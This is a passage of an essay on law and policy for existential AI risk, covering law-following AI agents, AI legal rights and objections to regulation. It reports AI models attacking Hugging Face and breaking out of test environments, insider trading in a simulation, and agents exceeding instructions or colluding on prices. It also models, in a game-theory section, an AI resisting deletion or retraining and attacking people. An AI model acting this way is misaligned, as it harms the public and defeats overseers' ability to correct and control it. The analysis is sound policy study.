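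He suggests licensing developers of high-risk systems, and finds it odd that governments license doctors but not the people who build machines to replace doctors' judgement. He also wants ethics to apply to whole companies and their business models, since an employee can't do much about a decision the company has already made. He warns that a list of principles without enforcement may give the public false assurance and give politicians an excuse not to regulate.

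### Imposing risk without consent

A company that knowingly kills people for profit has plainly done wrong. It is harder to say whether a company does wrong by exposing people to a chance of death, without their consent, when they may well come to no harm.

A rule against imposing any risk without consent would be far too strict. It would forbid ordinary driving, which puts pedestrians in some danger without their consent. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can meet this test because pedestrians also travel by car and eat food that comes by lorry, traffic laws limit the danger, and insurers compensate the injured.

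Frontier AI does much worse on Hansson's test. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot faces the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in California. She can't opt out, she had no say in the rules and she could never receive compensation.

The scale is also different. Here is an illustrative calculation, not a forecast:

1% chance of extinction × 8 billion people = 80 million expected deaths

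That is roughly as many people as died in the Second World War. The figure lets people compare a gamble with a certain loss. It doesn't mean that 80 million people will die, because in this example there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does.

For each person, a 1% chance of death is comparable to the risk of some common heart operations, which many patients accept after a surgeon explains the odds and they have the chance to refuse. Asking eight billion people individually is impossible, and a single refusal would block everything. Realistically, people would have to consent through their governments, as they do when democracies allow nuclear power stations.

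Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says no developer has asked humanity for permission. In a national poll that the institute published, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also reports that 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but some of them may have been undecided. The 64% is more useful evidence, though it comes from a campaign group and Americans can't consent for people in other countries.

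Supporters of rapid development can reply that stopping also gambles with people's lives. Suppose a woman has two years to live, and advanced AI would find a cure for her cancer in time. A government that halts the research has risked her life without her consent. Many people think killing is worse than failing to save, which counts against the developer, but a government that forbids the research is actively blocking a cure. Age also matters, because an 85-year-old with a failing heart may reasonably want scientists to hurry, while a child with seventy years ahead has more to lose if AI causes a catastrophe.

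Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who wants superintelligence prohibited, argues that people can build powerful AI tools for curing diseases without building autonomous machines smarter than themselves. If he is right, most of the medical case for risking superintelligence disappears. But if curing cancer or ageing requires something close to superintelligence, the sick have a real complaint against a ban.

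Another reply is that delay is also dangerous. The world would wait longer for AI that might help stop a pandemic, and a careful company that holds back may leave the market to a careless one. The second danger justifies a launch only if the launch keeps a worse system off the market. Suppose a careful lab's system has a 1% chance of causing extinction and its rival's has a 3% chance. If the careful lab's launch makes the rival give up, the risk falls from 3% to 1%. If both launch and the risks are independent, it rises to about 4%. Anthropic has long argued that safety-minded companies should be at the frontier of AI development, and none of its main rivals has stopped competing.

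### How a taboo restrained the nuclear powers

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that moral disapproval can sometimes restrain even companies and governments this powerful. Shortly after the Second World War, about 86% of Americans surveyed approved of the atomic bombing of Japan. Through the 1950s, many American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become as ordinary as any other weapon, yet no country has used one in war since 1945.

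The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 partly to a taboo, a widely shared belief that using them first is wrong. Fear of retaliation, the usual explanation, can't account for every case. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, she points out that neither North Vietnam nor Iraq in 1991 had nuclear weapons to fire back at the United States, and that the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using its own. She thinks the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, alongside deterrence and luck.

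*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) traces how the nuclear taboo developed, partly through individual leaders. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered a halt to further atomic attacks, telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. He later put the bombs under civilian control so that generals couldn't treat them like other weapons. In 1948 a United Nations commission grouped atomic weapons with poison gas and biological weapons as "weapons of mass destruction", which made it harder to describe an atomic bomb as just a larger explosive.

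Ordinary people and countries without nuclear weapons added to the pressure. Five hundred million people signed a petition in 1950 to ban the bomb. The Soviet Union backed the petition to discredit American weapons while building its own, but the petition still helped spread the taboo. The United States resisted the taboo for years because it relied on nuclear weapons for its defence. As years passed without a nuclear attack, people increasingly took non-use for granted. By the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, senior American officials barely discussed using the weapons deliberately.

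Evidence also suggests that the taboo against using nuclear weapons is fragile. In the survey experiment reported in *Atomic Aversion*, Americans had only a weak aversion to using them, and their answers depended largely on whether an attack would be militarily useful. Presidents and generals may feel the taboo more strongly than the public does, but the result suggests that people may drop a moral objection when they expect to gain enough. Anyone who believed they could control superintelligence might expect enormous gains from it.

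The nuclear taboo was also less demanding than a norm against superintelligence would have to be. It applied to using nuclear weapons, not building them, and governments had nearly 70,000 at the height of the arms race. A superintelligence might be dangerous as soon as someone built it, so a norm against using one would come too late. A violation would also be harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion, because engineers could argue for months about whether a new model counted as superintelligent.

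### The campaign for a norm against superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports building it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch, and by mid-2026 the institute listed 134,015. That is a large number for a letter about AI but far fewer than the 500 million signatures of 1950, even allowing for the many that communist governments organised.

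The Statement's supporters include Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. This range of supporters should make it harder for opponents to dismiss the norm as one party's policy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* compares the Statement with the centre's own 2023 letter, which acknowledged that AI could cause extinction but did not call for a ban. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed that earlier letter but weren't among the Statement's launch signatories, so agreement about the danger didn't extend to the remedy.

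The Statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support is enough. Such vagueness helps a petition attract people who disagree about details, but a legislature would have to settle both questions to turn the Statement into law.

A ban has limited support inside the AI companies. Several employees endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, and *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher quit in September, warning that the industry hadn't grasped the "civilizational stakes" of the rush to superintelligence. Far more staff have backed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a milder appeal in July for ways to pace automated AI research. Amodei signed that appeal and still opposes a pause, so signing it does not imply support for a ban.

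Employees could still have more influence than an equal number of outsiders, because a lab can't easily replace its best researchers. Mittelstadt finds some hope in protests by Google's staff. In 2018, after employees objected to a Pentagon contract, the company decided not to renew it. He also warns that people who put the public before their employer often face serious personal consequences.

Religious leaders can reach people who don't read safety reports. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) that addresses AI. In the extracts published as *‘The human person risks being reduced to a cog in a machine’* (2026), he observes that governments once guided most innovation but private companies, many of them multinational, now drive it. He called for global rules in May and repeated his warnings at the Vatican in September,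 according to The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026).

At the end of October, Pope Leo said AI must be "disarmed" and asked governments to move towards banning weapons that choose their own targets. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, quotes him as saying that people must be ready to reject some uses of AI. He added that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. These two remarks were about the future of AI in general, not only weapons, so they also apply to superintelligence.

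Other religious groups have joined broader coalitions. The Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and several American trade unions endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. World leaders at the United Nations called in September for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In a *Statement* on the meeting, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the call but said the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions. In the nuclear case, countries without the weapons kept raising the subject at the United Nations for decades.

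### What ethics gives law

A law against a danger that has never happened needs a good reason, because companies will challenge it in court and voters will ask why they must give up the benefits. The argument about consent provides one. It seems fair to make a developer who wants to expose everyone to a risk show that the risk is acceptable, and this supports requiring approval before release. People can also reach the same rule from different starting points. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, writes in *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that Pope Leo's encyclical closely echoes established principles of international law.

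Moral teaching of this kind has influenced legislation before. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) was signed on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on the condition of workers. Catholic politicians in several countries drew on the earlier encyclical when they argued for labour laws.

Ethics can also give a law legitimacy, meaning that people accept its authority even when they dislike the result. Marchant found that legitimacy made soft law more effective, and it matters for statutes too. If most voters think a limit on AI is a trick by the leading companies to keep out competitors, the next government can repeal it without losing much support. Repeal is harder if churches, unions and scientists have all publicly asked for the limit.

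Enforcement also depends on willing compliance, because no inspector can watch every computer or read every message. If a lab hid a dangerous training run, an employee would probably find out long before a regulator did. To report it, she would have to believe that hiding it was wrong and care enough to speak up even if no law protected her job.

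## Building AI systems that obey the law

An employee whose boss orders her to hide a dangerous training run can refuse the order or report it. As AI agents (systems that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision) take over more of a lab's work, fewer people can do either. Statutes, lawsuits and ethics codes apply to the people who build and use AI systems, and some scholars now want rules that bind the systems as well.

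*AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) argues that laws against human misuse are welcome but won't be enough once AI systems can cause a catastrophe without human help. Existing law assumes that someone is in charge. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) discusses systems that have escaped their owner's control, where fining the owner would not stop the system, and systems whose owner has disappeared, where there is nobody to fine.

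### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes jobs should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. It calls an agent that will break the law for its boss an "AI henchman". Today, a president who wants to jail his opponents needs police officers, clerks and technicians to cooperate, and some of them will refuse. If AI henchmen did all those jobs, he would need almost nobody's cooperation. Lawsuits are a weak safeguard because governments and officials are often immune from them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore proposes that before governments give agents official power, they check that the agents obey the law even when instructed not to.

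Earlier writers on law-abiding AI mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code, which works badly for laws that use words like "reasonable". Current AI models can read statutes and court decisions directly. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future AI agents to find the relevant law, track changes to it and consult a human lawyer in hard cases.

O'Keefe and colleagues would make an AI agent a "legal actor", which has duties but need not have any rights. The law already separates the two for small children, who have rights but few duties. The obvious precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which O'Keefe and colleagues mention and reject as a model. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) offers a better precedent in Spain's "entities without legal personality". One such entity is an estate that no heir has yet accepted, which can owe tax.

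Many crimes also require intent, and philosophers disagree about whether software can intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court could treat an intention as a plan or disposition to bring about a result, and infer it from what the software did.

Giving an AI agent legal duties achieves little unless someone builds it to respect them, so the proposal also places duties on people. Developers might have to take reasonable care to make their agents follow the law, and customers might be liable for knowingly using agents that don't. An agent would need a minimum score on a test of obedience to the law before anyone could deploy it for the most sensitive government work.

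O'Keefe and colleagues say their case doesn't depend on AI threatening human survival, but their proposal matters a good deal if AI does threaten it. Most imagined takeovers involve computer intrusion, theft, fraud or killing. An agent that reliably refused to commit those crimes would be much less dangerous, and it would also refuse to help a terrorist make a pathogen. California's SB 53 already partly links AI risk to crime. The risks it covers include a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

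### Why law might be a better target than values

Developers could instead train agents to be good, but they would have to decide what "good" means. In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator, which Google had adjusted to show a wider range of people, produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Critics took this as proof that a few engineers in California were building their politics into everyone's software. O'Keefe and colleagues think law is a more legitimate standard, at least in a democracy, because elected representatives write it and courts settle what it means. Nobody has the authority to settle ethical disputes that way.

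O'Keefe proposed an earlier version of the idea in an online forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*, which explained that an AI would only have to follow a defined set of laws, not every law. A commenter objected that an AI that follows human preferences will obey any obviously good law anyway. The objection depends on people's preferences agreeing, but they often conflict, which is one reason legislatures exist.

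Researchers have since extended the idea into a field called legal alignment. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers borrow legal methods as well as legal rules. If a system has been instructed to "respect privacy" and a user asks it to unmask an anonymous account, it could consider the purpose of the privacy instruction and compare similar past cases, much as a judge would. An AI that manages someone's money could follow the principles that govern human agents, such as staying within its authority and asking when an instruction is unclear.

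Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a lower bound for safe behaviour, because plenty of harmful conduct is legal. They also say compliance is no substitute for regulating developers or holding them liable.

### The constitutions that developers write

Developers already train models on written rules. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution. It introduced a training method in which an AI model judges possible answers against the written principles, and training favours the answers that fit them best. The 2023 constitution told the model to prefer responses with the least connection to illegal, fraudulent or manipulative activity. It also drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Kolt and colleagues note that it gave little guidance on what to do when its principles conflicted, a problem Anthropic tried to fix in its 2026 revision.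 OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, requires models to comply with applicable laws and ranks instructions in a "chain of command".

The company that writes one of these documents also interprets and amends it, and, unlike with a country's constitution, no voter or independent court can overrule the company. Kolt and colleagues would give outsiders access to the versions that developers actually use, with trade secrets removed, and might require independent tests of whether models obey the law. Publication would let people criticise the rules, but even an excellent constitution only describes how the developer hopes its models will behave.

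### Do present systems keep rules?

An agent might break the law because its owner wants it to, or because training failed to give it the goals its owner intended. Law-following AI mainly addresses the first problem, and it works only if developers have largely solved the second. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that current alignment techniques often fail, so even an owner who wants a law-abiding agent may not get one.

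Most existing tests measure how well models understand the law, not whether they obey it. In one experiment that Kolt and colleagues cite, an AI model running a simulated share portfolio traded on inside information. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, which refused 85% to 99% of forbidden requests, depending on the test. Those rates are useful for a chatbot, but an agent that refused 99% of a million opportunities to commit a crime would still commit 10,000 crimes.

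OpenAI has reported cases of agents exceeding their instructions outside experiments. Agents might also behave worse in groups than alone. For example, Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems could collude to fix prices. A developer might therefore test one agent, find it honest and then deploy thousands of copies that break the law together.

### When the law is the problem

Even if developers solved all of this and could build agents that never broke the law, the law could still have gaps, because legislators wrote most laws for people, who are slow, get tired and can't copy themselves. A large number of trading agents, for example, might manipulate a market in a way that no statute forbids. Kolt and colleagues call such undiscovered weaknesses "legal zero-days", after the term for software flaws that nobody has had time to fix. They want systems to respect the purpose of a law as well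 as its wording, but judges often disagree about what a law's purpose is.

Perfect obedience to the law could also do harm. A self-driving car that never exceeded the speed limit might get a dying passenger to hospital too late.

Countries' laws conflict too. An agent might run on a server in Ireland for a customer in India, using a model from a Californian company, and harm someone in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues list several ways to choose which country's law applies but don't settle on one. The choice matters less for the worst outcomes, because nearly every country prohibits murder and computer intrusion. It would matter more for something like a cap on AI research, which only some countries might impose.

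The harder problem is that whoever controls a government can change its laws. Kolt and colleagues say an aligned system must clearly refuse to carry out laws that support genocide or slavery. But an agent that decides which laws are too unjust to obey is relying on values again, probably ones its developer chose. International human rights law might serve as a backstop, although governments disagree about what it requires. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a suggestion that military AI systems could stay out of a genuine constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. That would deny an obedient army to the legitimate government as well as to a would-be dictator.

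AI systems may also help write the laws meant to restrain them. If legislators rely on AI to draft bills and judges rely on it to interpret laws, the systems could gradually loosen their own limits. People could lose control of their future this way without anyone breaking a law.

### Giving AI something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) start from the opposite assumption, that alignment has partly failed. They consider an AI that can plan strategically, is roughly as capable as a human and has goals that differ from people's. Such an AI might win a fight with humanity, but it couldn't be sure of winning.

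Under current law the AI is its developer's property. The developer will want to delete or retrain it, because a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. Deletion would prevent the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist, which gives people even more reason to act quickly. The table shows this as a game with invented payoffs. "Attack" means trying to disable the other side permanently, which for people includes deleting or retraining the AI.

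| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

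Threatening to punish the AI for attacking wouldn't change its choice, because it already expects people to delete it. A legal right not to be deleted would help only under some conditions. Suppose people could make the AI work for them but had to treat it better than they otherwise would. The AI would obey only if it got more than 1,000, and people would prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they kept more than 3,000. With 5,000 to divide, they could keep 3,500 and give the AI 1,500. If a one-sided attack were more destructive and left only 3,999 to divide, no division would satisfy both. People could also take the right away later, and the AI would have good reason to expect that, since honouring the right leaves them with less.

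Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a fight. But courts could enforce a small trade, such as a new vaccine in return for computing time. Neither side would deliver first without a court, because it might get nothing back. Enforcement makes keeping the deal the better choice for both. The AI needs property rights so that nobody can confiscate its computing time, and the right to sue so that nobody can dictate the terms of a trade by threatening to destroy it.

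In the model, each side gains 3 from each completed trade. After 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won with a surprise attack. The game now looks like this:

| | People attack | People keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI keeps trading** | AI 0, people 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Trading is now the best choice for each side if it expects the other to trade. But if the AI expects an attack, it still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Contracts make peace possible in this game but don't guarantee it. A frightened government or a suspicious AI could still start a war that neither wanted.

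### How long trade would keep the peace

The calculation assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only if both sides are patient enough. If each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000 in total, less than a surprise attack would be worth. The break-even rate is 0.06% per trade. With thousands of trades a day, both sides could easily be patient enough, unless one of them expected the trading to end soon.

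Trading could end if people had nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that, because of comparative advantage, people could remain useful even if AI became better than them at every job. Suppose an AI can inspect a pipeline in one hour and a person takes five. If the AI could earn $1,000 in that hour by designing drugs, it would still gain by paying the person $100 to do the inspection. The argument is sound as long as AI labour stays scarce, but if the AI could run another copy of itself for $20, it would give the inspection to the copy.

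Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past, and an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners, and AI systems may have less reason than either country to keep trading because they could quickly copy their own workforce.

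Rights could also make an AI more dangerous by letting it grow rich. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI with property has something to lose, so the threat of fines could deter it from buying weapons or redesigning itself to be more capable. Fines work only while someone is strong enough to collect them. Salib and Goldstein's argument excludes any system that could reliably overpower humanity, so their plan might prevent conflict for some years before superintelligence and then stop working.

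The two approaches could complement each other. O'Keefe and colleagues hope to make obeying the law one of an agent's basic drives. If the training worked, it would restrain even a very powerful system with nothing to lose. Trade might restrain a system whose training had failed, if the system wasn't too powerful.

### Legal personhood as a precaution

Brensing proposes a more limited kind of legal status. An AI system would act through an operating company, which would have a defined purpose and could own assets, sign contracts and be sued. A holding company under human control would own the operating company and bear final liability. Corporations already have legal personality without being conscious, so his plan doesn't require anyone to decide whether an AI has feelings. He is developing a pilot with limited companies in the European Union.

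The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has objected to letting algorithms run companies, because people could use them to avoid responsibility and hide illegal business. Brensing's holding company partly answers this objection, since a victim would still have humans to sue. But the holding company would need enough money to pay the victim, and an owner who expected trouble could leave it with almost none.

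Brensing also wants people to be able to reverse the arrangement, which is prudent while nobody knows how such companies would behave. But Salib and Goldstein's model depends on the AI expecting to keep what it earns. If the human owners could dissolve the company whenever they liked, the AI would have much less reason to choose trade over an attack.

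## The case against regulating for existential risk

Licences, damages, treaties and legal duties for AI systems all impose burdens, and many people think existential risk doesn't justify them. Some opponents say the rules would do more harm than good, and others say they wouldn't work at all. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, takes the second view in *Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard Against AI Existential Risks*. It also complains that talk of "Terminator scenarios" distracts from the more pressing threat of bad actors.

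A burdensome rule can still be worth having if it prevents a large enough harm, so the objection that safety rules would be useless is more serious than the objection that they would be burdensome. The two objections are also hard to reconcile. If safety rules slowed American developers so much that China took the lead, they would clearly be having an effect. A critic can hold both views only by arguing that the rules would restrain careful developers but miss the dangerous ones.

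### Too speculative to guide a rule

*The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), a chapter in the Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence, argues that regulators couldn't tell which lines of research threaten humanity, partly because the risks are neither imminent nor probable. Regulators would hold back useful work without knowing whether they had stopped anything dangerous. The chapter argues instead for subsidizing AI that poses no existential threat, which would also build up knowledge of the possible dangers.

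In 2016, the most famous AI system was one that had beaten a champion at the board game Go. A government trying to prevent an AI catastrophe then might well have restricted game-playing programs and ignored programs that predict the next word in a sentence, which is how today's frontier models began.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy because nobody can tell how accurate they are. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, and human extinction has never happened. But only survivors can check this record, so the absence of extinction is weak evidence of safety. The record also includes no period in which anyone had built superintelligence.

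Critics who find the danger too speculative usually want the law to deal with proven harms and particular uses. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took this position in February in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He wants to update the existing rules for each sector and use. People who understand medicine would then oversee medical AI systems, and developers could largely predict what those overseers would require.

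The incidents of summer 2026 exposed a gap in that approach. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the models that attacked Hugging Face and government websites were still in development or testing. The public had no access to them, so there was no commercial use to regulate.

Part of the argument that the risk is speculative is also out of date, because AI progress was not slowing in 2026. City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, attacked the AI safety movement's forecasts on the ground that "Progress is slowing, not accelerating". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reports that this length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much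 as 27 hours by November 2026.

Such rapid progress makes it much harder to call the danger remote, though it doesn't show that extinction is likely. Regulators also know more than they did in 2022. After the Hugging Face attack, they can name specific conduct to restrict, such as running experimental agents in environments the agents can break out of. The chapter's objection still has some force, because rules based on past accidents may not cover future ones.

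### Deciding without a probability

Under deep uncertainty, experts disagree about how likely a harm is and even how it would come about, so multiplying its probability by its damage gives little guidance on whether to regulate. Preparing for the worst case doesn't resolve the question either, because a ban on AI could also end in extinction if AI would have helped to stop a lethal pandemic. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market R Street Institute, argues that sweeping limits on AI could create existential risks of their own by depriving people of technologies that reduce other dangers.

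Governments can instead look for measures that cost fairly little if the sceptics are right and help a great deal if they are wrong. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes one such strategy, called "Freedom of Action", from RAND, an American think tank. The United States would spend money now on tools for checking compliance with international agreements, on tracking who has large amounts of computing power, on regulators with technical expertise and on emergency plans. It could decide later whether to use them.

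| Policy now | If the danger never appears | If the danger does appear |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | Saves money and paperwork | Officials start from nothing, perhaps with months to act |
| Inspectors, incident reports and emergency plans | Wastes a modest amount | Officials can act quickly, if they get a warning |
| An immediate ban | People lose many of AI's benefits | Prevents the catastrophe, if other countries join |

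Under the middle policy, a government does not have to identify dangerous lines of research in advance. The weakness of this policy is that the government can lose options while it waits. For example, nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A government could reduce this problem by announcing beforehand which events would trigger a halt, because officials in a crisis can always find reasons to wait for more evidence.

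### Handing the lead to a rival

Thierer calls bans and pauses futile because many countries would refuse to join them. According to R Street's summary of his study, no major power will "preemptively tie its hands" while its adversaries are improving their own AI. If a careful country stops and a careless one continues, the careless one eventually builds the most powerful systems, leaving the world with much the same danger and worse people in charge of it. Thierer still thinks treaties can help with some malicious uses of AI, as they have with nuclear and chemical weapons.

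President Trump made a blunter version of the argument at the United Nations on 22 September. He said he would not stifle an industry that would be bigger than the industrial revolution (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). He also said that the United States leads China "by a lot" and will keep it that way (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that nothing justified a pause or new global structures to limit the technology (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*).

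The White House also opposes global controls for reasons unrelated to China. In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that AI rules must be local because people in different places have different needs, and that centralised control would slow adoption, especially in poorer countries. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he said the world had abandoned for decades. The comparison has some merit. Coal pollution has killed far more people than reactor accidents have, so excessive caution about nuclear power has probably led to many deaths. But engineers can improve reactor designs after an accident, which would be impossible after an AI catastrophe that killed everyone.

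Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the administration was still talking to allies about joint responses to certain national security threats. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that national sovereignty won't protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad creates with AI's help, or from a cyberattack that copies itself across borders.

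The competition argument also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first can control it. If that is true, an authoritarian government with superintelligence is a frightening prospect, and a lead in the race is very valuable. Otherwise, winning the race would not prevent a catastrophe and would only determine which country it starts in.

Even a country that wants to stay ahead can use some of its lead for safety. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) would pause American AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. The American lead is a matter of months, so competition with China is a good reason to keep a one-sided pause short, as his plan would. But it is a poor reason to oppose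 outside inspectors or incident reports, which take much less time.

The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a United Nations framework. But Roytburg reports that China, like the United States, stayed out when leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures. This leaves open whether the two countries could reach a workable agreement.

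### Zuckerberg's trust in the market

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, objects to a coordinated slowdown for reasons that don't depend on China. Three days after Amodei called for one, Zuckerberg replied that every AI company already has good reason to go at a safe pace. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his argument that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, so companies that want customers must align their models. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, agreed that a company should pause if its own product is unsafe, but said companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can".

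Zuckerberg also gave the example of Meta's Muse agent, which the company delayed for several months to make it safe and secure, without asking any competitor to do the same. He expects companies' "significant liability" for harm to keep them careful, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

The Muse delay is evidence that a company will give up some revenue for safety when a mistake would hurt its own customers. But customers can only punish problems they know about, such as an agent booking the wrong flight, and they won't know about the problem with an agent that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do something worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers. Liability also stops deterring a company once the possible damage exceeds everything it owns.

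In the same post, Zuckerberg advised companies to devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The industry would probably be safer if every company did this, and a coordinated slowdown is meant to ensure that they all do.

### Who would gain power

Regulation can favour large companies even when nobody intends it to. From the New World, a newsletter critical of AI regulation, cites an estimate that complying with one federal reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours. That is more than half of one employee's working year, which would burden a ten-person start-up far more than Google. Kratsios similarly argues that a focus on speculative risks entrenches incumbents. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it promotes rules that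 suit itself.

Revenue thresholds like California's partly address this concern by sparing start-ups most of the duties. But a small company with an unusually efficient training method could build something dangerous without any inspector knowing. A licensing system like the one in the MONITOR Act is more likely than a reporting rule to entrench incumbents, because a small company that couldn't afford the approval process would have no product to sell.

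Some critics worry more about government power. People use AI for research, journalism, policing and war, so an agency that can withhold permission for AI could influence all of them. Kratsios warned in New Delhi that safety could become an excuse for "tyrannical control", and Thierer thinks attempts to control AI worldwide could lead to mass surveillance. How much surveillance a limit needs depends largely on how low it is set. With a high limit, inspectors could watch only a few companies with enormous data centres, but to enforce MIRI's limit they would have to look for clusters of little more than 16 chips, which fit in a single cabinet.

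The worry about government power is reasonable, given the Trump administration's record. Roytburg reports that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a rare step against an American company, and that the administration had stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. After Amodei's September essay, Trump called the existential threat a "hoax", claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and singled out Amodei by name.

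All this happened without any federal law on frontier safety, so blocking such a law doesn't protect AI companies from political pressure. A well-drafted statute might even help protect them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to give written reasons for a long suspension, and its orders would expire. By contrast, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so no statute defines or limits what it may do.

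Power can also concentrate without regulation. Altman told the Security Council that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions about AI by themselves. If one company built superintelligence and could control it, its executives might have more power than any regulator has ever had.

### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world but stayed under human control. They reject the picture of AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species.

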